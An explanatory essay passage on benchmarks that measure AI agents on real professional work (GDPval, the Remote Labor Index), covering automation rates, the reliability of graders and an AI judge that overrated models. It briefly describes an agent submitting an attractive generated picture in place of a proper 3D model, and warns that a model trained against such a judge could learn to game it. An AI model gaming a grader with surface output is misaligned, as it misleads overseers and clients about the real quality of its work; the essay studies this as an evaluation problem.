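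Test makers can also make tasks more like the work that users want done. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI based tasks in 44 occupations on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It published 220 of the tasks and offered an automatic grading service to other researchers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) went further by using whole projects, most of them collected from freelancers who had already completed the work.

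Each project in the Remote Labor Index has a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The 240 projects have a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. Only 10 are public, and the other 230 are kept private for testing.

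In October 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work on GDPval, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval covers particular tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while their Remote Labor Index requires complete projects in fields such as architecture and video production. Both benchmarks use realistic work, so a company has to check which kind resembles its own before relying on either score, even if the tasks are kept secret.

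The best automation rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer model. On 240 projects, those rates correspond to 38 and 99 successes, up from 6 in October 2025.

The rise came from better models and also from improvements the Center for AI Safety made to the agents' setup for the 15.8% result. Each agent could spend up to 24 hours on a project and use more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. The usual budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5, which costs more to run, had $150. The result is useful to a business that can provide the same setup, but less useful for measuring how much the models themselves improved.

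Keeping a benchmark's projects hidden doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each piece of past work, so a developer could buy 10,000 comparable projects for about $410,000. But a model that learned from 10,000 varied commissions would probably get better at freelance work in general, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Practising the format of a multiple-choice exam has much less value outside the exam. The best argument for using paid work as a target is that the easiest way to raise the score may also make the model more useful.

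The argument depends on reliable grading. Mazeika and colleagues report that their human evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but that is weak evidence of reliability when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Agreement will be better evidence at an automation rate of 41%, because evaluators can no longer agree just by rejecting nearly everything.

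Human grading is also slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to test whether it could do the grading instead. The center set the judge's pass mark so that its results matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried the judge on two new ones.

| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
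| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as the human evaluators had, with a correlation of 0.90, but it rated the new ones two to three times as capable as they were. Evaluating these projects required opening and inspecting files in professional software, which AI agents still did badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that looked only at the picture would have overrated the work. If a company used such a judge to reward a model in training, the model could learn to produce more pictures like that.

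The same projects could therefore serve both purposes with different graders. A developer could use the AI judge to compare versions of an agent every day, and people could grade the finished agent before anyone relied on its automation rate. OpenAI similarly warns that GDPval's automatic grader is not a full substitute for human experts. The grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

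An employer deciding whether to use a model can also test it on the employer's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did this for Epoch AI with six models. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. The results don't show how well the models would perform at a hospital or a law firm, but they bear directly on the work that Epoch AI might give them. An employer that keeps such tasks private also gives developers little reason or opportunity to train for them.
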